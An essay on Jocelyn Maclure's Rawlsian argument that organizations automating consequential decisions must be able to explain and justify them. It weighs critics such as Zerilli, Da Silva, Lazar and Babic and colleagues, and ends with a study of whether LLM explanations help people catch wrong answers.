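# Jocelyn Maclure's public-reason argument for explainable AI

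## Opaque models, explanation and public reason

Jocelyn Maclure is a philosopher of politics and AI ethics at McGill University. In *AI, Explainability and Public Reason*, a 2021 article, he argued that organizations that automate consequential decisions should have a legal duty to show that they can explain and justify those decisions. He derived this duty from John Rawls's idea of public reason, and he denied that the opacity of human minds excuses the opacity of machines.

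### Why a trained network is opaque

In older decision software, a programmer wrote the rules, and anyone who could read the code could read them. A neural network contains no such rules. Numbers describing a case enter at an input layer and pass through one or more hidden layers to an output such as "grant" or "refuse". Each unit after the input layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. Nobody chooses the weights. In the most common kind of training, a procedure starts from arbitrary values, compares the network's outputs with the right answers for many past cases, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process many times.

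A neural network's makers know its layout, training data and training procedure, and they can print out every weight, but they lack a way to interpret the weights. There may be billions of them, a single weight seldom stands for something like "income" or "late payment", and each output depends on huge numbers of them at once. Researchers now study trained networks by experiment, forming conjectures and trying to refute them, much as biologists study an organism they did not design.

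Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow when, for example, a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided" but may know the reasons or could find them out. Müller treats this as a matter of power, since the bank could end it by giving the reasons. Standard or "black box" opacity occurs with machine-learned models when even the bank's own analysts cannot trace how the model gets from input to output. Opacity is deep when the analysts could not possibly know what the system might do. Maclure's argument is mainly about black-box opacity, which differs from secrecy in that disclosure alone would not help, because the organization has nothing intelligible to disclose.

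### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One response is to avoid black boxes and use an interpretable model, such as a short points system or a small decision tree, that is simple enough for people to follow directly. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, recommend such models where developers can build them, but doubt that this will be possible everywhere. For text or images, a simple model that performs as well as a complex one is hard to find, and in some cases may not exist.

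The other response, post-hoc explanation, keeps the opaque model and adds a second method that produces an account of its output afterwards. LIME, a well-known method, works on one case at a time. Suppose a black-box model has refused a loan to an applicant, whom Babic and colleagues call Steve. LIME varies Steve's details slightly, records how the black box responds, and fits a simple linear model that roughly matches those responses near Steve's case. Steve then receives an explanation based on the simple model, such as that he would have got the loan if his income had been a certain amount higher.

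The trouble is that a straight line touching a curve stays close to it only near the point of contact. Another applicant, Stacey, is elsewhere on the curve, so she gets a different line, with different weights on income and debt, even though the same black box evaluated both applicants.

SHAP, the other leading method, uses a technique from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the fare is 10 dollars, and adding Bob raises it by 10. If Bob books first, the fare is 15, and adding Alice raises it by 5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a share of (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50 dollars and Bob a share of (10 + 15)/2 = 12.50, which add up to the fare of 20. SHAP treats the facts about an applicant as the passengers and the model's prediction as the fare. The shares add up correctly, but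 they describe one way of dividing the result and don't show how the model produced it.

Babic and colleagues conclude that both methods rationalize decisions after the fact. That is fair as a claim about the model's inner workings, but it may understate what the methods can do. Anyone with access to the black box can raise Steve's income figure, run the model again and see whether the result changes. A post-hoc explanation can therefore be right about what would have changed one result but wrong about how the model generally works. People who receive such an explanation can't easily tell how much they have learned.

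### An invented case: the benefits office

Take an invented benefits office that scores each claim by a simple rule:

score = 2 × missed forms + 3 × changes of address

The office refuses any claim that scores 6 or more. A claimant who has missed two forms and moved once scores 4 + 3 = 7, so the office refuses her claim.

| Case | Missed forms | Changes of address | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
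| The claimant | 2 | 1 | 7 | Refused |
| The same claimant, one form fewer | 1 | 1 | 5 | Passed |
| The same claimant, no move | 2 | 0 | 4 | Passed |
| Someone with perfect paperwork who moved twice | 0 | 2 | 6 | Refused |

Because this model is interpretable, the claimant can see that one form made the difference. If she posted that form and the office lost it, she knows what to contest. An official can check the arithmetic, and a critic who has never met any claimant can work out the last line of the table, which shows that the office refuses people who filed everything on time but had to move twice.

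If the office replaced the rule with a neural network trained on its past decisions, and the network happened to decide all four cases as the rule did, the claimant would still be refused. But she could not see that the missed form mattered, the official could not see whether the move counted at all, and nobody would know how the network treats people with two moves until someone thought to test for them. From a post-hoc explanation, she might correctly learn that she would have passed if she had missed one fewer form. She would not learn how the network treats the person with perfect paperwork, whose case lies elsewhere on the curve.

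Under the readable rule, the claimant has a complete explanation of her score, since she knows exactly which facts produced it and how much each contributed. She may still ask why missed forms and changes of address are grounds for refusing anyone. The missed forms may make it impossible to verify her income. But she may have missed them because she was in hospital, and moved because her landlord evicted her, in which case the office is penalizing her for the kind of trouble that benefits exist to relieve. The formula cannot show whether these are good grounds for refusal. To defend it, the office would need reasons about the purpose of the benefit, how often the score is wrong, and who is harmed when it is.

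Those reasons would be a justification. Müller observes that a person who asks "why?" after a refusal usually wants a justification, and that a causal account alone will not satisfy her. Babic and colleagues make the distinction in terms from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is what makes the act right. There can also be a normative reason for a decision that did not motivate it. If the claimant's income is above the legal limit, there is a good reason to refuse her, even though the score was not based on her income.

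### Rawls's public reason

People disagree about what makes a ground for refusal good, and some of that disagreement comes from their religious and moral views. The American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) thought a free society would always have such disagreement, because people who are free to think will arrive at conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, many of them reasonable. He developed his answer, public reason, in *Political Liberalism* (1993; expanded edition, 2005) and restated it in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). In a 1998 letter to his editor, he called the essay "by far the best statement" of his views on the subject.

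According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, if everyone agreed, or if disagreement were always a sign of somebody's error, it would be hard to see why political principles should have to be acceptable to others as well as true. For Rawls, citizens hold political power jointly, as equals, and use it to coerce one another through law. He concludes that on fundamental questions they owe each other reasons that do not presuppose one side's whole view of the world.

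Rawls's idea of public reason applies to judges (most strictly), to government officials such as legislators and chief executives, and to candidates for office and the people who run their campaigns. It applies less directly to ordinary citizens, who should ask themselves which laws they would enact as legislators, and for what reasons, and should hold officials to the same standard. Rawls insists that this duty is moral, not legal, because a legal duty would be incompatible with freedom of speech. Public reason does not apply to the media or to what he calls the background culture, which includes churches, universities and associations of all kinds.

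Rawls also limits public reason to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. He explains in a note that the essentials concern which political rights and liberties a written constitution may reasonably include. Matters of basic justice concern the basic structure of society and include questions of economic and social justice that a constitution does not cover.

The criterion of reciprocity determines whether a reason is acceptable. People who propose terms of cooperation must believe that others, as free equals, could reasonably agree to those terms without being dominated or manipulated. Rawls's example is Michael Servetus, whom the authorities in Calvin's Geneva burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, but nobody could expect him to accept those reasons as a free and equal citizen. The benefits claimant who has read the formula and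 remains unconvinced is in a similar position, although much less is at stake for her.

The test is weaker than actual agreement, since citizens may think a law mistaken and still regard it as binding if its supporters offered reasons that others could reasonably have accepted. But those reasons have to come from political values, such as equal basic liberties and equality of opportunity, which people can hold whatever their religion or philosophy. This excludes secular moral doctrines as well as religious ones. Rawls would reject even a careful secular argument that some way of life is unworthy of a rational being as a basis for law. People may bring their deeper doctrines into political debate at any time, as long as in due course they also give properly political reasons sufficient to support the same conclusion. Rawls calls this condition the proviso. Public justification, which he describes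 as "argument addressed to others", should also rely on evidence and facts that are open to public view.

The invented office could defend its rule by saying that public money should go to people legally entitled to it, and that it cannot establish entitlement without the forms. Citizens of any faith or none could accept that as a reason, even if they thought the penalty too harsh. The office could not defend the rule by saying that poverty is a punishment from God, or that a life on benefits is an unworthy one. It is harder to think of a reason all citizens could accept for the three points per change of address.

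It is less clear whether Rawls would have asked the office for such a defence. Its rule applies a statute, and the criterion of reciprocity extends to statutes, but an official scoring one claim has a very different role from a supreme court deciding what the constitution protects. A bank or a private employer resembles such a court even less. Deriving a legal duty on organizations in general from public reason would therefore require extending it beyond the people and questions Rawls named. The free speech objection may be less of an obstacle, since it concerns citizens who argue about politics, and an organization that must account for its refusals is in a different position.

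### Maclure's criticism of Rawls, and Binns on algorithms

Maclure came to AI from this part of political philosophy. His McGill University profile, *Jocelyn Maclure*, lists a book on secularism that he wrote with the philosopher Charles Taylor. "On the public use of practical reason" (2006), whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, calls for a form of public reasoning that departs considerably from those of Rawls and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Maclure wanted to drop the generalizability test as a rule of argument and replace it with a norm of responsiveness to the claims of minorities. The test is roughly the demand that a reason count in public argument only if it could hold for everyone. He also wanted to admit a wider range of reasons, motives and styles of speech. Given this criticism of Rawls, it is a little surprising that he rested a legal duty on Rawls fifteen years later.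 The two positions are probably compatible, since one can reject Rawls's limits on what citizens say to each other and still hold that those with power over people owe them reasons.

Before Maclure, Binns (2017) had applied public reason to automated decisions in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, which appeared in print in 2018. He started from a question that discussions of accountability had left open, which is what should happen when someone rejects the justification they are given. Suppose a bank refuses a loan by algorithm and the customer demands a justification. The bank might cite the past successes of its machine-learning techniques, the science behind its psychometric test, or, in Binns's fanciful example, divine providence, and the customer could doubt any of these. If the bank's standards always prevail, accountability becomes a formality, but if the customer's always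 do, anyone with unusual views can overrule even an accurate and responsible system.

Binns proposes that the bank must justify its system by moral and scientific standards that all reasonable people could accept. The same constraint applies to complaints, so a tenant whom landlords used to favour for his religion has no valid complaint when a fairer scoring system ends that advantage. Binns allows that governments may have to meet a stricter standard than companies, but he applies the constraint to companies too, relying on later theorists who extend public reason beyond the state.

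Binns was fairly relaxed about opacity. He pointed out that many systems use simpler models than neural networks, and he saw promise in methods that explain single outputs from the outside, a family that includes LIME. Babic and colleagues, writing nine years later, have much less faith in these methods. If a model is unavoidably opaque and its owner can say only that a neural net produced the result, Binns thought that people may decide that the justification "fails by default". He added that how a system reached an output is sometimes the wrong thing to ask about. With a search engine, it may matter more to know whether its designers were aiming at popularity, authenticity or novelty.

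## Maclure's case for a legal duty to explain

In the abstract of his 2021 article, Maclure proposes a "strong explainability requirement", under which organizations that choose to automate decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities would have a legal obligation to show that they can explain and justify those decisions. He wants the law to require this before they use a system, whereas Binns leaves it to the public to judge an organization that can say only that a neural net produced the result.

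Because an organization has to demonstrate a capacity, its duty would cover its system as a whole, whether or not anyone had complained. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, instead gives individuals a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. But as Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) note in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, only a nonbinding recital spells out a right to have such a decision explained.

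### The steps of the argument

Maclure's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Some decisions bear on people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.
2. Those who make such decisions must have reasons for them that are publicly available and acceptable.
3. Nobody can get such reasons out of an opaque model.
4. So an organization that automates such a decision must be able to explain and justify it, and if it can't, it should not automate.

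The refused benefits claim clearly falls within the class of decisions Maclure has in mind. Losing the money harms the claimant's wellbeing, and if the statute entitles her to it, the refusal also violates her rights. The limits of the class are harder to identify because wellbeing is such a broad term. Zerilli and colleagues list uses of machine learning that range from music recommendations to medical diagnosis and university admissions, and even a poor music recommendation affects someone's wellbeing a little. A statute would need a threshold or a list of covered decisions, and how demanding the requirement was would depend a good deal on where legislators drew the line.

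Public reasons must be both available and acceptable. The benefits office's old scoring formula met the first condition, since anyone could read its grounds, but not all of them were clearly acceptable, and the three points per change of address looked doubtful. The neural network fails the first condition because nobody knows what its grounds are. Maclure wants reasons in the open so that people can scrutinize and assess automated decisions, and that scrutiny may well end in rejection. An office could therefore explain a decision and still fail his requirement, which also asks for justification.

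Maclure uses "acceptable" to mean that a reason should be "at least compatible with" a political conception of justice. This is less demanding than Rawls's requirement that reasons on fundamental questions come from political values, and it suits administrative work better. The reason "You missed two forms" does not state a political value, but it is compatible with one if the forms help the office pay the right people.

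Maclure writes that, with an opaque model, AI researchers cannot "translate a segment of the code into a set of justifications". Strictly speaking, nobody can do that with the readable formula either, but officials who use it at least know what they have to defend. Officials who use the network don't know whether moving house counted against the claimant, so they cannot begin to say whether it should have. A post-hoc explanation would, at most, help them with her case alone.

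Maclure calls this condition a "public reason deficit". The telecoms company Orange applies the phrase on its research blog to people who cannot understand an institution's AI-assisted decision about them because the reasoning is not publicly accessible and justifiable.

There is a gap between the last two steps, because the organization may have reasons from another source even if nobody can get them out of the model. For example, an official might reread the file and find that the claimant's income is above the legal limit. Maclure allows for this, and it helps that he places the duty on organizations. The "strong" requirement is therefore less of a ban on neural networks than it sounds.

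### Does public reason reach a benefits office or a bank?

Rawls wrote about judges, legislators and candidates dealing with constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, but his account is also relevant to a public benefits office. In *Political Liberalism* he counted a social minimum covering citizens' basic needs among the constitutional essentials, so at least some benefits are close to his central concern. Officials also have only the power over claimants that legislators have given them by statute. A network that penalizes people for moving has in effect added a condition that no legislature debated. If legislators owe citizens public reasons for the conditions they attach to a benefit, letting the office refuse people on conditions that nobody can state would defeat the purpose of that duty.

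Administrative law already contains part of the duty. Lang (2021) writes that administrative decision-makers must explain their reasoning in certain contexts, and argues that machine learning may leave people without reasons they are legally entitled to. Where such an obligation exists, Maclure's proposal would extend it to the design and purchase of automated systems, and public reason would mainly explain why the obligation exists.

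Public reason is harder to apply to private firms, because a bank that refuses a loan does not coerce anyone in the name of all citizens. Binns extended it to companies by relying on theorists who had already applied it beyond the state. An alternative closer to Rawls draws on his 1997 essay, in which he wrote that principles of justice do not directly govern the internal life of associations, including business firms. The principles constrain associations from outside, to protect people's basic rights and opportunities. On this model, the bank need not reason like a court. Legislators would require lenders to explain their refusals, and the legislators would owe citizens a public reason for the law, such as equality of opportunity. Laws against discrimination in hiring and lending work in much the same way.

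Maclure says that the legal duty can be derived from the demands of public reason. This derivation looks sound for public bodies. If the argument for private firms goes through legislation, public reason gives legislators a respectable ground for imposing the duty, but they might reasonably decide not to after weighing it against the price of credit or the accuracy of the models. For banks and employers, the argument therefore probably supports a weaker conclusion, that such a law would be legitimate, unless one also accepts an extension of public reason that Rawls did not make.

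### The argument from the limitations of the human mind

Even if the duty applies, a defender of the network can ask why machines should have to meet a standard that people do not. This is the argument from the limitations of the human mind, which Zerilli and colleagues make with some care.

Zerilli and colleagues begin with how people explain their decisions. An official who explains a decision gives a few sentences about the factor that seemed to matter most. Philosophers call this practical reason, or reasoning about what to do. Such an explanation does not describe the mental processes behind the choice. When intuition and first impressions strongly influence the choice, the official may not know what those processes were. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks that a well-dressed applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. No credit checker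 would record appearance as a reason, and many would sincerely deny that it affected their decision.

Experiments on "choice blindness" give this some support. Peters (2023) describes one in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

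If people's sincere reasons can be this far from the causes of their choices, it seems unfair to dismiss LIME because it only approximates the black box. The double standard could also do harm. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 2018 report in which a UK House of Lords committee accepted that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems. The committee still wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if it was somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that this could keep better tools out of the fields with most to gain, and leave the decisions to people who cannot meet the standard either. In the benefits office, if the network wrongly refuses fewer claimants than the officials do, a rule against opaque models means some people entitled to money will not get it.

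Zerilli and colleagues still favour a legal right to explanation, and they say that one cannot appeal a decision without knowing its basis. But they reject the idea that a good explanation must expose a system's "innards". Maclure asks for reasons in ordinary language, which a list of the system's weights would not provide, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. They still disagree about whether the opacity of human minds lowers the standard for machines.

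The psychological evidence is also too weak for the conclusion Zerilli and colleagues draw from it. Peters points out that they go from claiming that people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives to flatly denying that human decisions are more transparent than algorithmic ones. The experiments support the first claim, but they don't show that people are always mistaken, or that an official working from a file is as confused as someone choosing between two faces.

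### Atomistic bias

Maclure holds people and machines to the same standard of public reason, whereas some philosophers ask for a higher standard for machines. He argues that comparing a single mind with a single network leaves out the institutions in which people reason, an error he calls atomistic bias. His argument does not depend on individual minds being transparent.

Suppose an official in the invented office refuses the claimant because her tone on the telephone annoyed him, and sincerely believes he did so because of the missed forms. A psychologist would call his reason a rationalization. But he has to write it down, so the claimant can reply that she posted one of those forms. A second official, who has never spoken to her, can check the file, and a tribunal can ask whether the statute permits refusal on that ground. If the stated reason fails, the refusal fails too, even if nobody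 discovers that her tone influenced it. Maclure describes such institutional procedures, including court proceedings and administrative review, as "more deliberative and transparent".

An appeal can test whether a normative reason supported the refusal, even if the official's motivating reason remains unknown. This seems to answer the objection based on the choice-blindness experiments, in which nobody challenged the reasons participants gave.

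Zerilli and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that public decisions often pass through committees, juries and appellate courts, but argue that the reasoning has the same form however many people take part, since it still starts from beliefs and desires. That may be true, but an appeal works because a second person can reject the first person's reason, whether or not their reasoning has the same form. Zerilli and colleagues also remark that appeals depend on knowing the basis of a decision, which fits Maclure's view.

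The reply depends, though, on institutions that give reasons and hear appeals. The credit checker who prefers a clean-shaven applicant may work for a lender that does neither, and the comparison is then close to one between a single human mind and a single neural network. Maclure could consistently say that the human lender fails the standard too, but then it is hard to see why the legal duty should cover only automated decisions.

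Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, finds a similar difference between people and machines in medicine. Doctors may be unable to say why they admitted one patient and sent another home, but other people can often work it out from the norms doctors absorb in training. Adams also discusses a model, based on a real one, that predicts deaths from pneumonia and has learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the training data did die less often, because hospitals had treated them especially aggressively in intensive care. Someone who knows medical practice can explain why the doctors did that. The model learned that these patients died less often but not that the treatment was the reason, so a hospital that relied on its predictions might send asthmatic patients home.

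Social explanations of this kind do not always justify a decision. If officials refuse people who move often because their office habitually distrusts them, a sociologist could discover the habit and explain the refusal, but the claimant would still have no acceptable reason for it. Adams recognizes that the Rawlsian tradition asks decision-makers to give their reasons themselves, but thinks this demand needs further defence. The example suggests one defence, which is that requiring officials to state their reasons gives the claimant something to contest.

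### Institutional answers

Maclure accepts that if institutions can make up for opaque minds, they may be able to do the same for opaque models. He treats interpretable models as one possible answer to the explainability problem, and considers social and institutional answers "in many cases more trustworthy than techno-scientific ones". One such answer is a human in the loop, a person who must review or confirm the system's output before it takes effect.

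Suppose the network in the benefits office recommends refusing a claim. An official then opens the file, and she may refuse the claim only if she finds a ground in the statute and is prepared to put it in writing. If she finds that the claimant's income is over the limit, the claimant can answer with her payslips, and whether the refusal is right no longer depends on how the network reached its recommendation. If the official finds no ground, she must pay the claim. LIME, by contrast, produces an explanation for a bad refusal as readily as for a good one, and the refusal stands in both cases.

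All this depends on the official having the time to read files and the authority to disagree with the recommendations. If she confirms every one with the same standard paragraph, she is signing decisions without adding any reasoning.

Even a careful official could miss unfairness in how files are selected for her review. Suppose the network mostly selects people who have moved house. She finds real defects in their claims and gives a good reason for each refusal, but other claimants with the same defects get their money because nobody looked at their files. The office therefore treats people who move worse than everyone else. A single appeal is unlikely to reveal this, because someone has to compare the people the network selects with those it passes over. An organization that had to show it could justify its decisions would presumably need to make such comparisons regularly.

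Critics have asked why anyone needs to explain the model at all if institutions can do this much. Maclure's position is easiest to defend where the system is fully automated, because nobody has read the claimant's file. Unless somebody can say what the model relied on, the office cannot give the claimant a specific reason in its letter.

### Reasons as commitments

Peters offers another ground for treating people and machines differently, one that does not depend on courts or formal appeals. He argues that when people give a reason for a decision, they often commit themselves to acting in line with it, as well as reporting on their own minds. Suppose a hiring manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of relevant experience, then makes decisions that contradict this. Her colleagues will criticize her for being inconsistent, rather than conclude that experience matters to her only on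 some days. People learn to expect such criticism and adjust their conduct, so a reason that was inaccurate when given can become accurate later.

Peters uses this idea to reinterpret choice blindness. In follow-up studies, participants who had been tricked into defending a face they hadn't picked kept choosing that face when researchers showed them the same pairs again. In another study, participants rated a policy statement, and researchers then made it appear to some of them that they had endorsed the opposite view. Many did not notice and argued for that view. The change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

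Post-hoc methods have no comparable effect on the models they explain. If LIME reports that income decided Steve's loan application, the black box still uses the same weights for the next one. A network with fixed weights will normally give the same output for the same inputs, whereas a tired official may not. But the explanation does not constrain the network's later outputs. Peters worries that explanations phrased like human reasons will mislead people, who are used to reasons that commit the person giving them.

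This partly supports Maclure against the claim that minds and networks are equally opaque. Peters says that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and he leaves open whether algorithms might do better overall. The experiments concern faces and policy ratings, so they are only indirect evidence about officials with heavy caseloads. The participants also stuck to reasons they had made up, which is a problem if we want good decisions. If an official announces that people who move often are unreliable and applies this consistently for years, his decisions are predictable but no better justified. Claimants would still need an appeal where someone could tell him he was wrong.

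The two arguments fit together best when applied to the organization, which can make commitments that its network cannot. A law could hold the benefits office to the reasons in its letters. If the office told one claimant that it had refused her over missed forms alone, a later claimant with perfect paperwork could cite that letter. The office would then have to override or retrain the network when its outputs contradicted the office's stated reasons.

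## Critics who say a justified decision needs no explainable model

Michael Da Silva, a legal philosopher who writes about medical AI, published the fullest reply to Maclure in 2023. He agrees that we should look at institutions rather than isolated minds, but he thinks doing so counts against a strong explainability requirement.

### Da Silva's dilemma

Da Silva sees no reason to hold a diagnostic network to a stricter standard than lithium, which doctors have long prescribed without understanding how it helps. If public reason required people who use a tool to know how it works, those prescriptions would be illegitimate, but few people think they are. A patient who consents to lithium is entitled to hear about its risks, its benefits and the alternatives. In many places the law does not require her doctor to add that nobody knows how it works.

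Suppose instead that public reason requires only good reasons for permitting the tool. An opaque tool can meet that requirement, since a regulator might say that in trials the network found more cancers than doctors did and raised fewer false alarms. But defenders of opaque medical AI never denied that hospitals need such reasons, so on this reading Maclure has not answered them. The public-reason requirement is therefore either stricter than what we require of medicine in general or one that opaque tools can meet.

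Da Silva then uses Maclure's appeal to institutions against him. Ethics boards oversee the trials of a new medical tool, and regulators review its safety and efficacy. In Canada, provincial officials decide whether the public system will pay for a product, often after further studies of its quality and cost. Doctors who use the tool are bound by professional guidelines and answerable to the courts. If such procedures make up for the opacity of a doctor's mind, he argues, they should also make up for a model's, since they test how well a treatment works, whether a doctor or a model recommended it. Da Silva admits that the standards of evidence are often too low, but says the same is true for drugs. He would raise the standards and add regular audits after a tool goes on sale.

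Da Silva imagines a medical tool that has done well for years on diverse populations and on data quite unlike its training data. Someone runs SHAP on it and gets a bizarre explanation of which inputs mattered. Da Silva would investigate but keep the tool on the market, because patients would be worse off without it.

Some of this disagreement comes from how Da Silva reads Maclure. He interprets the explainability requirement as barring opaque models, which Maclure's version does not strictly do. He is also fairly modest about what he has shown, since he mainly defends lower-risk medical tools that have passed rigorous testing. Still, he thinks a tool's good record over many patients can justify relying on it for the next one, whereas Maclure wants reasons that bear on the decision itself.

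### From the patient to the refused claimant

The patient on lithium agreed to take it, her doctor wants her to get better, and if the drug fails they will probably notice and try something else. Little of this is true of the claimant in the hypothetical benefits office. She did not choose the network, and the office saves money by refusing her. If the refusal is wrong, nobody can tell until somebody contests it.

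Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that we tolerate opacity in medicine because researchers can measure outcomes in trials and because we have grounds to trust doctors whose interests match ours. Governments and companies often use predictive systems where these conditions don't hold. If a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts rearrest, nobody will learn what that defendant would have done if released.

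Accuracy also serves a different purpose in the two cases. Suppose the network agrees with a careful tribunal 97 times in 100. That is a good reason for the office to buy it, but it is useless to this claimant as a reason for refusing her, because the office could say exactly the same to the three people the network got wrong. Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu, who are critical of explainability requirements, give a similar example in a 2026 article. At a parole hearing, it isn't enough to show that the psychiatrist who predicts reoffending is extremely reliable, because the prisoner wants to know what makes him dangerous.

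For decisions about rationing care, Da Silva relies on a framework by Norman Daniels and James Sabin that requires public decisions, reasons that those affected can accept as relevant, and a chance of review. A tribunal could give the benefits claimant such a review by ignoring the network and deciding afresh from the file whether the statute entitles her to the money. This would protect her without anyone explaining the network, and it is probably his best reply. But she would have to prepare without knowing whether to bring payslips or proof of postage. Other claimants, unable to guess what went wrong, might never appeal. So his argument works for a well-tested diagnostic tool but fails for the benefits office unless somebody gives the claimant a reason specific to her case.

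### A right to justification

Babic and colleagues think that what matters to people subject to automated decisions is a right to a justification, by which they mean an acceptable ethical case for how a decision process distributes benefits and harms. On their view, a reliable model with such a justification deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

They use two examples about queues for donated organs. In one, a simple and fully transparent algorithm weighs all the proper factors, but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Understanding this algorithm would make people trust it less. In the other, an opaque algorithm ranks 100 patients. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, one of the Black patients, is 57th. A LIME approximation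 of the model would not help him. He needs a justification for this ordering based on each patient's need and chance of surviving the operation, and it is hard to see what that justification could be.

Babic and colleagues compare justification to an appeal in the American federal courts, where the appellate judge reviews the trial judge's stated reasons and not her motives.

The comparison supports Maclure's view of institutions about as well as it supports that of Babic and colleagues, who note an exception in a footnote. Evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter, however good her opinion was. They call this case extreme, but an undisclosed penalty for moving house resembles the bribe in one respect, because both show that something other than the stated reasons was deciding cases.

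Muralidharan and Savulescu go further and argue that if a decision is justifiable, there is no remaining reason to want transparency. They imagine an opaque model paired with a second model, trained on moral philosophy among other things, that writes an argument for each recommendation. In their main example, the opaque model recommends palliative care for Dave, a cancer patient, partly because of his ethnicity, while his doctor favours chemotherapy. Shared meals matter enormously in Dave's culture, and chemotherapy would ruin his enjoyment of food. Learning that the model used his ethnicity would tell him nothing useful and might lead him to reject the right treatment. An argument about food and his values would help him and his doctor see why the recommendation was correct. Models often rely on stand-ins, as this one does with ethnicity, so an accurate account of how a model reached a decision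 can leave out the reasons that justify it.

Muralidharan and Savulescu also raise a case that appears to count against their view. A bank's model rejects Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, and a second model generates the explanation that his score is below 720. That threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, but the bank typically rejects similar white applicants only below 660. Each rejection letter is defensible on its own. Muralidharan and Savulescu answer that regular audits could compare the letters and expose the inconsistency, and that even a readable model would need such audits. This is right, but it means that Sam's protection comes from the audit rather than from his letter, which gives him a respectable reason that did not decide his case.

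Savulescu co-wrote both 2026 articles, which are in tension over who should write the justifications. He and Muralidharan describe a machine that writes them, but in the article with Babic and Cohen he doubts that anyone should automate the task, because facts about what most people believe cannot settle what is right.

### Lazar's duty to explain the system

Lazar agrees that citizens do not need a technical account of a model's internals, but he denies that justifying a decision is enough, because those who govern must also answer for how they decide and by what right. Suppose every person the benefits office refuses really is ineligible, but the criteria were set by a software contractor whom nobody authorized to interpret the statute. Each refusal would be justified, but citizens would still have a complaint about who is governing them.

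He therefore proposes a publicity requirement, under which a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether those who hold power are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Officials owe an explanation mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person refused. They can meet this duty by explaining the decision system, including the rules it applies, the data behind it, whether small changes in a file would reverse the result, and who approved each step.

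His example is Robodebt, an automated Australian system that sent thousands of demands for repayment of welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system relied on averaging people's income, a rule it should not have applied. To discover this, lawyers needed to know the rule, which can be stated in a sentence, and would not have needed an account of a neural network's weights.

Lazar still cares how the model works, however. He wants systems to decide "for the right reasons", and says developers should, where possible, build models that let people identify how much each feature contributed. On that point he is closer to Maclure than to Babic and colleagues.

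Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects that Lazar's test is too legalistic. When the pandemic cancelled school-leaving exams in the United Kingdom, the government used an algorithm to assign A-level grades from each school's past results and its teachers' rankings. Almost 40 percent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst. The algorithm followed rules, the education secretary had authorized it, and it broke no discrimination law, so on Pamuk's reading it passes the test. The public still thought it unfair, and two senior officials resigned. People were able to object because the government had explained its aims, chiefly preventing grade inflation, and how those aims had shaped the results for different schools.

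Lazar could reply that the algorithm failed his separate standard for whether power serves good ends. But he ties the duty of explanation to procedure and authority. Pamuk would also require officials to explain who gains and who loses, which seems a worthwhile addition. In the benefits office, this would force someone to say how the network affects people who move.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

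Muralidharan and Savulescu predict that an expert who reads an argument for a wrong decision will be more likely to notice that the decision is wrong, because the argument must contain a factual error or a bad inference. This is an empirical claim, and it matters for Maclure's argument too, because a human in the loop is little use if explanations make her more credulous.

In a discouraging older study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people given a simple, visible model understood it better but were worse at correcting its large mistakes. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar test with language models. They gave high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not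 enough to solve the problems. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones from an AI, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. They were divided into five groups of 25, and each group saw different material alongside the answers.

Palod and colleagues report overall accuracy and the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half the answers were wrong, those two figures also determine the share of wrong answers they accepted.

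| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it is correct | 75% | 58% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people readier to accept both right and wrong answers. Only arguments on both sides came with a clear rise in the acceptance of right answers and a fall in the acceptance of wrong ones. However, each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgments, so a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues also say that explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that measure, false trust was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for the one-sided argument.

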